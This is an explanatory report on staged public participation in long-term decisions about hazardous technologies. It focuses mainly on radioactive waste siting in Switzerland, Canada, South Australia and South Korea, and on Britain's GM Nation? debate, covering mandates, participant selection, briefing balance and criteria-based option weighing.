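# Public participation in long-term decisions about hazardous technologies, and its effect on outcomes

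## What staged public consultation is and why long-lived hazards call for it

Staged public consultation is public participation repeated at successive points of one long decision, each with its own question and result. Governments developed it mainly for radioactive waste, which stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. Most countries with such waste intend to bury it in a deep geological repository, a facility several hundred metres underground that should isolate it permanently. Even Finland, which is ahead of every other European country, plans to close its repository only in about 2120, according to *Effective and democratic long-term radioactive waste governance* (Dekker and van Est, 2025). By then, nobody who chose the site will be alive. Whether the method would also suit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is a newer and much less settled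 question.

Any staged consultation has a sponsor, which pays for and organises it, and a decision-maker, which has the legal power to decide. These may be the same body or different ones, and it helps to find out early. In the Swiss search for a repository, the Federal Office of Energy set up the regional conferences where local people give their views (Emmenegger 2026, *Safety and participation*). But Nagra, the waste producers' co-operative, proposes the site, and the nuclear safety inspectorate judges whether it is safe. Persuading the organisers of a meeting therefore does not mean persuading the people who assess the rock.

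### Decide, announce, defend

Before staged consultation, waste agencies usually had their specialists find the best site, told the people living there, and then defended the choice. In *Stepwise Decision Making for the Long-Term Management of Radioactive Waste*, Pescatore and Vàri (2004) call this by its common name, "decide, announce and defend", and contrast it with a newer practice of "engage, interact and co-operate", in which the quality of the process counts about as much as the engineering.

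The older practice of leaving siting to experts made sense geologically, since residents are unlikely to improve on geologists' judgment of which rock will hold waste longest, but residents could still stop a project. At the end of the 1980s the French waste agency ANDRA and the geological survey BRGM picked sites that looked excellent on technical grounds, without working out how to deal with the people nearby. In February 1990 the prime minister, Michel Rocard, responded to local opposition with a one-year moratorium, according to COWAM 2 (2007), a European project on waste governance. In the United States the Department of Energy had narrowed ten potential sites to three by 1986, in Washington, Texas and Nevada, and all three faced serious local opposition, according to Western Confluence's *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository*. Congress ended the comparison early in 1987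 by naming Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only candidate. In Switzerland, local vetoes in 1995 and 2002 ended a project at Wellenberg. *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (Fiorino, 1989) describes American plans for ordinary hazardous-waste facilities stalling in the same way.

Meanwhile, the waste kept accumulating. In *Lessons from national approaches*, Flüeler (2024) reports more than 260,000 tonnes of high-level waste in surface stores worldwide and none in permanent disposal, based on the latest official figures he had, which were for 2016.

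Most governments have redesigned their programmes since the 1990s to involve affected people, and a 2011 European directive requires EU countries to organise public participation. It is unclear how much has really changed, because Emmenegger's review of the research finds that experts still frame the problem and that the public's power is often limited to questions of planning, procedure and fairness. Local resistance does not explain every delay, since unsuitable geology also slowed the British search.

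### What makes a decision long-horizon

Decisions about long-lived hazards differ from ordinary planning disputes in four ways. The harm can outlast the people who choose it, some of the uncertainty shrinks only with time, the burdens and benefits fall on different places and generations, and some of the choices are hard or impossible to undo. Radioactive waste has all four features, while many other projects have only one or two. A motorway, for example, burdens a few villages for the benefit of everyone else, but the ministers who order it live to use it.

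The first feature weakens the usual checks on a bad decision. Voters can punish a minister only if the minister is still in office, and courts can award damages only if somebody is still liable. Drawing on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, Flüeler argues that nobody can assign liability for such hazards in the long run, and that no payment makes up for irreversible harm.

Waiting reduces some uncertainty, because engineers learn about a rock formation by drilling into it and residents learn whether an agency keeps its word by watching it for some years. But Flüeler also points out that uncertainty about the condition of the buried waste grows with time, and uncertainty about the society around it grows even more. A country can learn a good deal about its clay from thirty years of study, but almost nothing about who will live above it in the year 5000.

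The host community bears a local risk for a benefit shared more widely, and later generations bear a risk from the waste left by electricity they never used. Flüeler adds a third imbalance, between the standing of experts and lay people when they disagree about the evidence. He also argues that a country can't avoid the problem by waiting, because postponement is itself a decision and leaves the waste in surface stores.

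Pescatore and Vàri point out that a repository takes decades to develop, so some of the people with a stake in it have not been born yet. They cannot be consulted now, but a series of consultations over forty years can include some of them later.

### Informing, consulting, deliberating and sharing power

People use "participation" to mean anything from receiving a leaflet to holding a veto. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked its forms on eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result. She had been chief adviser on participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for urban neighbourhoods, and most of her examples describe meetings that went badly.

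The bottom rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy, which she does not count as participation because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" people. She calls the next three rungs tokenism: informing, consultation and placation (seats on a committee that can advise but not decide). The top rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, where citizens can bargain, hold most of the seats, or run the programme themselves.

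Arnstein accepts that informing and consulting, two of the middle rungs, can be legitimate first steps. But they become tokenism when officials offer nothing more, because people then cannot make anyone act on what they said. In Providence, Rhode Island, residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white asked why a plan put four small playgrounds in the white district and only two in the black one. An official answered with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most of the residents did not follow it, and they endorsed the plan. In New Haven, officials called a public meeting about a grant proposal they had already drawn up, and asked for a show of hands on who favoured a health clinic.

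In *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, Rowe and Frewer classify public engagement by the flow of information rather than by power. In communication, information flows from the sponsor to the public. In consultation it flows from the public to the sponsor, and in participation it flows both ways. Their "consultation" is narrower than "staged consultation", which may involve any of the three at different stages.

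Deliberation has no rung of its own on the ladder of participation. *Understanding Risk* (US National Research Council, 1996) describes it as bringing in knowledge and judgments from several perspectives, so that participants come to understand a question in the light of other people's views, even if they don't end up agreeing. The usual way to arrange this is a mini-public, a group of ordinary people who learn about a question, discuss it and give a judgment. They are normally chosen by a lottery that balances the group by characteristics such as age and sex. Fiorino describes an early example from Minnesota in 1984, where five regional panels on farming and water quality each sent three members to a state-wide panel that advised the legislature. The panels deliberated a great deal but made no decisions, whereas a local referendum can decide a question with little deliberation.

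One process can also offer different levels of participation on different questions. The Swiss regional conferences negotiated over where to put the repository's surface buildings, which Emmenegger regards as genuine involvement. On the safety of the rock, the original plan gave residents a forum of experts who published answers to their questions. The forum had answered 169 questions by the end of 2022. Residents wanted more, and in 2011 the Federal Office of Energy allowed lay safety panels. These panels could question the experts' assessments, but the inspectorate kept the power to approve them.

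Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was simplified, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs. Long-lived hazards add a difficulty that she had no reason to consider. Full control by the host community, the top rung, is not automatically the right choice for them, because it gives the decision to the people who live there now, who are only some of those at risk.

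### Three reasons for participation, and three things to measure

Webler and Tuler (1998), in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*, credit Fiorino, then an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, with sorting the reasons for involving the public into three kinds. (They cite his 1989 article; others cite one from 1990.) The normative reason is that people in a democracy have a right to take part in decisions that affect them. The instrumental reason is that participation helps an agency achieve other goals, such as a decision that people accept and do not fight in court. The substantive reason is that lay people know things that scientists miss, so involving them improves the decision.

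*Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) treats the three reasons for participation as standards for judging it, which is useful because each predicts a different result. If participation is a right, an evaluator should look at who took part, how early, and on what terms, regardless of whether anyone liked the outcome. If it is meant to win acceptance, the evidence is in lawsuits, protests and whether the decision survives the next election. If it is meant to improve the decision, the evaluator has to find something in the decision that the experts would have left out or got wrong. Arnstein describes such a case in Denver. Planners assumed that poor residents, overcharged by local shopkeepers, needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave them credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and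 agreed to set up credit institutions.

Participation can achieve one of these results without the others. In the 1970s the US Army Corps of Engineers ran open planning programmes that Fiorino calls often exemplary, apparently hoping that participants would come to support its projects. Participants rated the process highly but still disagreed with the projects. That looks like a success by the normative standard and a disappointment by the instrumental one. It doesn't show whether the decisions had legitimacy, meaning that people accept a decision as rightfully made, including people who dislike it. Someone can think a dam is a mistake and still think the Corps was entitled to build it. Whether a decision deserves that acceptance is a separate question.

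These arguments don't by themselves show that participation is worth having. Webler and Tuler note that opponents argue on the same three grounds. An opponent can say that a few dozen volunteers have no mandate, that open meetings give objectors time to organise, and that lay people will get the science wrong. All three complaints are sometimes true. On the instrumental side, some evidence suggests that power matters more to people than money. Fiorino cites a survey of five Massachusetts towns in which offers of compensation had almost no effect on willingness to accept a waste facility, while letting local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections had the most. But the survey asked about a hypothetical facility, which is easier to accept than a real one nearby.

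### Collingridge's dilemma and the case for steps

It is hard to decide when to consult the public. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects show, jobs, factories, habits and laws have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

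Public consultation is hard to time well. Early on, a proposal has no site, design or track record, so people have little to judge. By the time those exist, very little is left to decide. Fiorino's main complaint in 1989 was that organised interest groups took part in American risk policy while ordinary citizens had little share of the power. He also remarked in passing that participation often came too late and served only to identify likely opponents.

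Staging makes each commitment smaller, though it does not remove the dilemma. Pescatore and Vàri describe a plan made of steps that are reversible as far as is practical, with the public involved in each step and in reviewing the results of earlier ones. A country can decide early whether to bury its waste and what requirements a site must meet, then choose between two valleys after drilling in both. Some steps, such as digging a shaft, cannot be reversed. Pescatore and Vàri propose identifying those steps beforehand and stopping for a review at each one.

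The Swiss search shows what an extra look can be worth. In 2014 Nagra proposed to concentrate on two regions, Zurich North-East and Jura East, and to drop a third, Northern Lägern. Various stakeholders objected, and the safety inspectorate made Nagra keep it in. After deeper investigation of all three, Nagra announced in September 2022 that it preferred Northern Lägern, and it applied for a licence there in November 2024. Had the list closed for good in 2014, the site that Nagra itself came to prefer would have been off it. (This is a point in favour of staging more than of lay participation: it took a regulator with legal power to reopen the list.)

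Engineers adopted staging before governments did. Dekker and van Est trace it to the wish to adapt repository designs to new knowledge, and say that governments took it up to gain legitimacy only after protest had halted their progress. The two purposes are fairly compatible but distinct, and a programme can be excellent at revising its engineering while ignoring everyone who lives nearby.

Staged consultation helps only with what people can learn between one stage and the next, and no stage will show whether waste canisters hold for fifty thousand years. It also requires a hazard for which decisions can be delayed. Spent fuel can stay in a surface store for decades while people debate what to do with it, at some cost and risk. Staging would help less with a technology whose developers keep working on it between consultations.

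Pescatore and Vàri concede that added checkpoints make a process longer and less certain, and that progress will not be linear. Long timetables can also make a decision seem less urgent. The Netherlands planned to choose a site in 2100, and is now revising its approach because such a distant date gave nobody a reason to act. Flüeler is wary of reversibility as a slogan. He ranks permanent protection above the ability to intervene, and notes that nobody has yet shown whether keeping waste retrievable does any good. Dekker and van Est compared ten European countries and call the stepwise approach promising, but they found no blueprint that one country can simply copy from another.

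### The order of steps

A staged consultation has a natural order, although real ones return to earlier stages. It starts with defining the problem and the goal, which COWAM 2's *Quality of Decision-making Processes* puts at the top of its recommendations. Flüeler thinks countries have tended to work in the reverse order, arguing about technology and cost first and ethics last, when they ought to choose the technology based on their principles.

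Next the sponsor decides who takes part, which may be a mini-public, the residents of a region, organised groups, or some mixture. The options are then set out, because people cannot choose sensibly among options they have not seen. Arnstein mentions surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else was available, which might have included free health insurance. Canada's study of 2002–2005 is the fullest attempt to weigh the options for nuclear waste against values the public supplied.

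The decision then passes through gates, which are points where a project must meet a stated condition or get a named body's agreement before it can continue. Some countries also give communities the right to withdraw from a siting process before a stated date without penalty.

Reporting back means telling participants what the decision-maker did with each of their comments, and why. It belongs at the end of every stage, because people who have heard nothing about the last round have little reason to turn up for the next.

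Evaluation is the last stage, but the decision-maker needs to prepare for it before the first meeting by writing down what it intends to do. Without that record, nobody can later distinguish uptake from influence. Uptake is the share of participants' proposals that appears in the final decision, and it is easy to count. Most people want to know about influence, which is the difference between the decision taken and the one that would have been taken without participation. If a sponsor adopts nine proposals out of ten but had already planned to do all nine, uptake is 90 per cent and influence is nil.

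## Setting the question, the mandate and the participants

Before the first meeting, a sponsor has to decide how wide a question to ask, what the decision-maker will promise to do with the answer, and who will take part. These choices affect each other. A government can hardly promise to follow the answer to a vague question, and few people will give up three weekends to take part if they think the government has already decided.

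Three large consultations show the range of questions and participants. In 2003 Britain held GM Nation?, a debate about growing genetically modified crops commercially, which anyone could join. The Open University puts the number of feedback forms at about 37,000. In 2016 South Australia asked a citizens' jury about taking other countries' nuclear waste for money. Most reports give the jury about 350 members, but Carson (2017), in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, counts 328. Carson is research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which oversaw the jury, so hers is an insider's account, though a fairly self-critical one. In 2017 South Korea asked 471 people whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. Participedia, an online collection of case studies, describes that process step by step.

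| | GM Nation?, 2003 | South Australian jury, 2016 | Shin-Gori, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What do people think of growing GM crops commercially? | In what circumstances, if any, should the state take foreign nuclear waste? | Finish the two reactors or cancel them? |
| Promise | To inform the decision | To make public input central to the decision | To respect the recommendation |
| Recruitment | Open to all | Lottery | Lottery, balanced by opinion as well as age and sex |
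| Verdict | 54% of forms: never grow GM crops | Two thirds: not in any circumstances | 59.5%: finish them |
| Afterwards | Ministers free to decide either way | Premier kept the idea alive, then dropped it | Work resumed within weeks |

### How wide a question to ask

South Korea's question was the narrowest of the three. People can learn enough to answer a narrow question in about a month, and the government then knows what to do. Work on the reactors had stopped when they were 28.8 per cent complete and had cost about 1.6 trillion won, according to POWER's *Saeul 3’s Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* (2026). The result came out on 20 October 2017, and building resumed in November. Shin-Gori 5, now called Saeul 3, first sustained a chain reaction in April 2026, and its owner aimed to begin commercial operation that October.

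A narrow question is a problem because it takes earlier decisions for granted. In The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, a journalist who wanted the reactors cancelled complains that the industry kept pointing to the money already spent, which nobody could recover either way. The complaint is partly fair, but a reactor that is more than a quarter built costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, and participants could reasonably take that into account. A better complaint is that the question came too late, because by 2017 construction had already settled much of what the public might have decided.

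The organisers also asked about the wider policy in the same survey, and 53.2 per cent wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power while 35.5 per cent wanted to keep relying on it. A country can finish two reactors and then build no more, so this result is consistent with the one on the reactors, although The Dissolve calls the combination contradictory. The article also reports a more interesting criticism from Ko Haksoo, a professor at Seoul National University, who says that people tend to avoid extreme options and that putting both questions in one survey let them give something to each side. Nobody can know how they would have voted if they had been asked only about the reactors.

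A sponsor can also offer a short list of options. According to Participedia, the Japanese government put three scenarios for energy policy in 2030 to the public in 2012 and used a deliberative poll as part of the debate. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, gives them information and time to discuss it, then surveys them again. Three options give participants more choice than two, but the officials who wrote the list had already excluded all others.

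South Australia's question allowed jurors to set conditions as well as answer yes or no. An earlier jury of 52 people had chosen which parts of a Royal Commission's report on the nuclear industry the whole state ought to discuss. Carson says that these jurors were more satisfied than those on the final jury, partly because their task was less divisive. The final jury mostly ignored the option of setting conditions, but it gave the government reasons that a vote alone would not have provided. Its 50-page report raised the economics, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016).

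GM Nation? had the widest question. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes its aim of giving the government information about "the nature and spectrum of the public's views". Such a wide question can reveal concerns the sponsor did not think to ask about. According to Enviweb's *British Public Says 'No' to GMO Crops*, participants distrusted both the government's handling of the issue and the companies promoting the technology. Evidence about the crops themselves would not have revealed this distrust. But it is hard to turn a spectrum of views into a decision about a particular crop.

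A wide question works best at the start, while several options are still open, as in Canada's study of 2002–2005. A narrow question is better suited to later stages. Sponsors who ask a narrow question early appear to be trying to control the answer, while those who ask a wide one late can no longer use most of what they hear.

### What the decision-maker promises

The weakest useful promise a government can make to participants is to listen to them. This is defensible because ministers answer to voters and may have to weigh a trade agreement or a budget that participants never saw. But the promise gives people little reason to take part, and no decision could break it. After the 2003 public debate on GM crops, the British government could say that the debate had informed its decision, whatever it decided.

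South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, went much further and promised to respect whatever the commission running the deliberation recommended, according to Aju Daily. He had campaigned on stopping the two reactors. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he accepted the vote when it went the other way, and asked supporters of his pledge to do the same. A president's promise to respect the result is more convincing when keeping it means giving up a campaign pledge than when the result is the one he wanted.

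It also raises a problem of democratic principle, which The Dissolve strongly emphasises. Millions of people had voted for Moon, who had said he would cancel the reactors, and he then passed the question to 471 unelected people. Moon remained responsible for the decision because the verdict was not legally binding, but this is a weak defence, since he had promised in advance not to use his own judgment. Such a promise is easier to defend when the decision-maker has not just won an election on the same question.

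Even a sincere promise may not survive a change of government. When Moon accepted the verdict, he also said that South Korea would build no more new reactors, in line with the majority's wish to use less nuclear power. In January 2026 a later government confirmed that it would build two. World Nuclear News' *Plans for two new reactors confirmed by South Korea* (2026) describes the consultation for this decision as two policy discussions and an opinion poll, in which more than 80 per cent of respondents thought nuclear power necessary. Public opinion may well have changed in eight years, but the 2017 deliberation did not settle the country's long-term policy, even if participants hoped it would.

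South Australia's promise was somewhere between these two. The premier, Jay Weatherill, wanted the community's input to be visible and central to the final decision. newDemocracy Foundation's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement* describes the result as a "gateway decision" on whether there was broad social consent to continue. A juror could not have known from either description what the government would do if two thirds of the jury said no.

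The government hesitated. Weatherill first said that all community views had to be considered. His government then proposed a referendum, but *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?*, reposted on the activist site linksunten, quotes a Green member of the upper house who said that the government lacked the votes there to hold one. Another article reposted on the site reports that Weatherill called the plan "dead" in 2017. By then the opposition Liberals had also come out against it, so the jury was not solely responsible for the outcome.

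A promise to give the public some influence, but not the final decision, works better if it is specific. The decision-maker can say beforehand what level of support it will treat as consent and when it will reply, and can commit to publishing its reasons if it departs from the recommendation.

### Who takes part

Open meetings give everyone a chance to speak, including people with unusual knowledge or a lot to lose. But they are poor evidence of what the public thinks, because people with strong views are more likely to attend. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by a campaign group, reports that only 8 per cent of those who returned the GM Nation? form were happy to eat GM food. Collecting more forms does little to correct this kind of bias. If opponents are three times as likely as everyone else to return one, they will be as over-represented among 37,000 forms as among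 370.

The organisers knew this, and set up ten separate focus groups that left out people who already knew a lot about GM crops or were involved in the controversy. Members also learned about the subject and discussed it, so these were not a control group in the experimental sense, though they are sometimes described as one. Each group met at the start of the debate and again at the end. *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reports that attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the issue. At an open meeting, that pattern could mean only that people with hard attitudes engage more. Following the same people over time helps to show whether their attitudes hardened as they engaged.

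(Learning about a technology does not always turn people against it. *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, a comparison of the Japanese and Korean deliberative polls, reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in Japan, while in South Korea deliberation strengthened support for finishing the reactors.)

A stratified lottery deals with self-selection by inviting people at random and then balancing the group. In South Korea the organisers divided the population into 160 categories by region, sex and age, and drew a sample of 20,000 people. They asked them their opinion of the reactors and whether they would take part in the deliberation, and 5,981 were interested. From those the organisers drew 500, balanced by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Of the 500, 478 came to the first session and 471 voted.

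Only 5,981 of the 20,000 people sampled, about 30 per cent, were interested in taking part, and this is the weak point. They probably had more free time than the rest, or were keener to argue about energy policy. Balancing participants by opinion corrects one difference between the willing and the unwilling, but not differences that nobody measured. Fishkin, who devised deliberative polling, wrote *Why deliberative polling?* before the Korean poll took place. It recommended interviewing a comparison group from the original 20,000 at the time of the final weekend. A comparison group helps to show how far people changed their minds because of the deliberation rather than the news, though it does not remove the bias.

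South Australia's jury was more open to doubt. Its organisers matched jurors to the state's population but not to its opinions on nuclear waste. *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, an article in the industry publication World Nuclear News, describes the jury as weighted towards people who opted in. Carson disagrees, and puts the share of jurors with strong views at about 5 per cent, similar to the wider community. But she also says that meeting on both days of a weekend lowered the response to invitations, and that recruiting some activists may be inevitable on such a contentious issue. In the later sessions, some jurors stuck red dots on their name tags to signal "no", and the organisers noted about thirty comments from others who felt intimidated.

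According to *Loud and Clear*, a campaign group's report, public support for the waste plan stayed at 48–49 per cent. The jury was much more hostile, but the difference doesn't show whether its members had learned something the public had not, the recruitment had favoured opponents, or the red dots had swayed the jurors.

#### People with more at stake

Even a perfect lottery gives people seats in proportion to their numbers, not to how much the decision affects them, and this flaw matters a great deal for hazardous sites. Carson believes that only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, although Aboriginal consent was one of the main issues. A national sample of 471 South Koreans will contain very few people who live beside a particular reactor, and The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) lists the neglect of local residents among the limits of the Shin-Gori process.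 Hwang's *Public deliberation in Korean society* (2022) also finds flaws in representativeness and inclusiveness, both in the Shin-Gori process and in a deliberation on college admissions.

Drawing participants by lottery from the host municipality is convenient, but it excludes neighbours whom radiation could also reach. In 2020 the operators of South Korea's Wolseong plant wanted to expand its store for spent fuel. The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee* reports that the committee in charge recruited 3,000 residents of Gyeongju, the host city, and chose 145 of them to deliberate. Support for the expansion came to 81.4 per cent. Opponents called the result invalid because it left out people in neighbouring Ulsan, according to the same newspaper's report on the resident vote.

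Reserving seats for stakeholders, such as companies, unions, councils and environmental groups, guarantees a voice to people whom a lottery would miss. They know the subject, and an agreement they reach is more likely to last because they could otherwise fight it. But only organised interests get seats, which was Fiorino's complaint about American risk policy. Their representatives also have to answer to their members, so they can't easily change their minds during the discussion. A stakeholder panel is divided into blocs from the start, and Carson thinks juries work because random groups don't usually split in this way.

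Giving each group a different job is often better. In South Korea, the organised sides supplied the arguments and a random sample judged them, while public debates around the country let others follow and comment. But the people living nearby had no separate say, which could have let them negotiate over safety and compensation without having to outvote the rest of the country.

#### How many people

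A random sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for a sample of 471. A 60–40 vote in a group of 50 could therefore easily come from an evenly divided public, but the same vote in a group of 471 probably would not. These margins don't include the bias from people declining to take part. Carson also found that a jury of more than 300 impressed journalists, who often ask how a few dozen people can represent anyone.

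Large groups make conversation difficult. Even in small groups of nine or ten, with an hour for each topic, South Korean participants complained that they had too little time to talk, and they spent some of that hour agreeing on one question for each side. With hindsight, Carson suggests running seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for three or four days each, then bringing them all together for the last two or three days. Each jury could hear different witnesses. Nobody has tried this on the waste question, though it seems a sensible way to combine detailed discussion with a large number of participants.

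### Who controls the information

Participants at first depend on what the organisers give them, so the side that writes the briefing has an advantage. The South Korean organisers therefore split a 70-page book between several authors. Their committee wrote two chapters explaining the process and the basic science, and each side wrote a chapter making its own case. Half the copies printed the two cases in reverse order, so neither side always came first. The sides also gave matching video lectures. At the final meeting, each side had two minutes to answer a question, two to rebut the other side and one to reply.

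Experts checked every numerical claim in the book, but nobody reviewed the rest. This was an important gap, because an advocate could say something misleading as long as it had no numbers in it. The advocates also had equal space but were not equally skilled. The Dissolve describes the nuclear industry as extremely well organised and its opponents as badly prepared, and quotes a participant who sided with one of the experts but found that expert's aggression hard to take.

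Balance can fail at the last minute as well. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, looked at what participants wrote when the final survey asked what the government should do next. Many wanted help for local residents, a subject that had hardly come up in the earlier material. But opponents of the reactors had spoken about it in a presentation just before the survey. Kim and Yim conclude that people gave too much weight to what they had heard last. It's a plausible explanation, though they had no comparison group that missed the presentation, and participants may simply have found it a good point. The opponents still lost the main vote. (Kim and Yim's own table has 275 of 471 people voting to finish the reactors, which is 58.4 per cent rather than the official 59.5, and they don't explain the difference.)

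Before the South Australian jury met, much of the state agency's public material was one-sided, although newDemocracy had advised the agency not to "sell" an outcome. Jurors later showed this material to the facilitators as proof that the government had already decided. On the first day, speakers defended the Royal Commission's process instead of describing what the state might build, a concrete bunker the size of a stadium, several hundred metres underground. Bland material doesn't work either. GM Nation? gave its meetings a video of farmers, scientists and consumers talking, and most meetings ignored it.

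Therefore, neither the sponsor nor either side should have the final say on the briefing. GM Nation? had an independent steering group, drawn from a commission on agricultural biotechnology, and separate evaluators from the University of East Anglia, according to Harmony's *UEA-MORI Genetically-modified (GM) Food Survey, 2003*. A steering group like this can commission each side's case, have someone check the written claims as well as the numbers, and publish everything. Participants should also be able to call their own witnesses, because opposing sides can overlook the same issue.

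Someone also has to decide beforehand who will correct false claims. During the South Australian jury, a rumour spread that newDemocracy's founder had energy interests that would benefit from a yes vote. Carson says it was untrue, but newDemocracy kept quiet for fear of interfering, and she remains unsure whether that was right. A correction from an independent fact-checker would have been less awkward than one from the organisation under attack.

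### People not yet born

A lottery cannot select people who have not been born, and young people, the nearest available substitute, are often missing too. Geysmans, Turcanu and Eeckhout (2025), in *Getting future generations involved*, note that most participation on radioactive waste concentrates on choosing a site rather than on the long stages that follow. They studied Belgians aged 16 to 25, using focus groups and a national survey of 1,200 people. Knowledge and perceptions of risk were much the same across age groups, but preferences about how to manage the waste differed. Including more young people could therefore change what a group wants to do with the waste, even though it might not change how dangerous the group thinks the waste is.

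Nuclear Waste Services, the body looking for a British repository site, ran a youth forum of 12 people for a year, according to Science in Parliament's *Youth Voices Shape Future of UK's Nuclear Waste Management*. The members questioned the strategy and presented their views to experts. A group of 12 convened by the developer cannot represent its generation, though it can raise good questions.

Another approach is to have living people argue for later ones. In Japan's Future Design experiments, some participants take the part of people living decades from now and negotiate with others who speak for the present. This may make a group take long-term consequences more seriously. A sponsor can test this by giving the same decision to similar groups, with and without the role, and comparing their choices. Even if the choices differ, participants are still guessing what later people will want.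 They can be fairly sure that those people will not want contaminated water, but much less sure whether they would prefer a sealed repository or one they can reopen.

Participants can role-play later generations, or an official can be appointed to speak for them, but nobody alive can check whether such a spokesperson is right, and the people represented can't dismiss a bad one. It therefore makes sense to treat these methods as a way to raise neglected questions rather than as extra votes. The organisers can also record the reasons for a decision, including the minority's, so that whoever reopens it in forty years knows what worried the first group.

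### Signs of a badly set mandate

People can often tell that a consultation is bad before it starts, for example because the sponsor has already ruled out the options that matter. Enviweb reports that many participants in GM Nation? thought the government had already decided to allow GM crops and that the debate was "only a camouflage". But such suspicions don't prove that the outcome is fixed. Green, in *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, describes the jury as part of the government's attempt to manufacture support for the plan, but the jury rejected it. In South Korea, critics thought that stopping construction before the deliberation put pressure on participants to vote against the reactors, but the participants voted for them.

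A sponsor can also rule some options out if it says so at the start and gives its reasons. It helps for the sponsor to ask which answer from participants would make the decision-maker act against its own wishes. For Moon, that answer was a majority for finishing the reactors. If the sponsor can't think of one, it is running an information campaign and should call it that.

Another bad sign is that nobody can name the person or body that will decide. A minister who needs parliament's agreement, for instance, can promise only to ask for it. Confusion over who runs the process also causes trouble. In South Australia, newDemocracy was supposed to oversee the jury but had no final say in practice, and it first met the project's advisory board on the morning the first jury began. Carson blames "too many layers of responsibility".

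Finally, the mandate should include a date for the decision-maker's reply. The South Australian jury reported on 6 November 2016, and its members waited until the following year for Weatherill to rule the plan out. Anyone invited to take part can ask for the date at the first meeting. A sponsor who can't give one probably hasn't agreed with the decision-maker on what happens after the participants report.

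## Weighing the options with public values

Once participants have a question, they need a way to compare the possible answers. Engineers can estimate how long a waste container will last, but they have no special authority on how much safety is worth giving up so that later generations can change the plan. In a common approach, specialists score each option against criteria that are chosen and weighted according to public values. Canada tried this for used nuclear fuel between 2002 and 2005, after failing to win support for a single option.

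### A concept with no alternatives

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, wanted to bury used nuclear fuel 500 to 1,000 metres down in the Canadian Shield, a huge area of ancient rock. In 1989 the federal government appointed an eight-person panel, chaired by Blair Seaborn, to review the idea. *Insights from the Panel Review Process* (Seaborn, 1998) describes 13 weeks of hearings in 16 communities, which ended in March 1997. The panel heard 531 speakers and received 536 written submissions.

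It concluded in 1998 that AECL had adequately shown the concept to be safe from a technical perspective, at least for a conceptual stage, but not from a social one. It also found that the concept lacked broad public support and advised the government not to start looking for a site.

Seaborn explains the phrase "safe from a social perspective" by describing how two groups read the same evidence. Those who took the technical view treated scientists' criticisms as ordinary peer review, which engineers could address before anyone licensed an actual repository. Low probabilities reassured them, and they were fairly comfortable with computer models of the distant future. Those who took the social view thought the concept had failed if reputable scientists had found serious flaws in it. They cared more about how bad an accident could be than about how unlikely it was. They also had more confidence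 in people watching over the waste than in a sealed repository designed to need no oversight.

The panel's phrase confuses whether the waste would leak with whether the public believes it would. But it does point to a disagreement among Canadians about whether to trust rock or future caretakers, which more engineering, such as a better groundwater model, could not have settled.

Many of the complaints about AECL's concept were specific. People disliked that it included no indefinite monitoring and no easy way to retrieve the waste if something went wrong. They thought AECL had considered too few worst cases. They also had nothing to compare the concept with, and Seaborn asks what would happen if the public rejected the only proposal.

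The panel's mandate made matters worse because the government had told it not to consider energy policy, so people could discuss the waste but not the reactors that produced it. The government had also promised a parallel review of electricity generation but did not hold it. Because AECL had not named a site, some people suspected that officials were hiding one they had in mind.

The panel recommended comparing three options: an improved version of AECL's concept, indefinite storage at the reactors, and storage at one central site. It also wanted a new agency to do this work, at arm's length from AECL and the electricity companies, with the main stakeholders represented on its board. In the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002, Parliament required a comparison of the same three methods, but it told the waste producers to set up the agency themselves. They created the Nuclear Waste Management Organization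 (NWMO) and kept control of its board. Leiss, in *An Assessment Method for Long-term Management of Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel*, describes the NWMO's legal framework as inherited from the panel and the government's response.

### Turning values into criteria

The NWMO had three years to make a recommendation. It counted more than 18,000 contributors to the study, including 500 specialists and 2,500 people who took part in dialogues run by Indigenous organisations (NWMO, 2005). That total doesn't show how much each person contributed. The most careful work on public values was a citizens' dialogue with 462 people, chosen to reflect the population, who met in day-long sessions around the country. Dowdeswell (2005), the NWMO's president at the time, reports in *The Continuing Quest* that they agreed on six core values to guide the decision.

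Before that dialogue took place, the NWMO had boiled down its early conversations with the public into ten questions, which it published for comment in 2003. Early the next year it asked nine specialists to turn them into criteria and try them out on the three methods. Ben-Eli, Neate and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Options*, explain how this team did it. They chose multi-attribute utility analysis, a method that economists and statisticians began developing in the 1940s. It has four steps:

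1. Identify the objectives.
2. Estimate how well each option would achieve each objective.
3. Give each objective a weight.
4. Combine the scores and weights, then see whether different weights would change the result.

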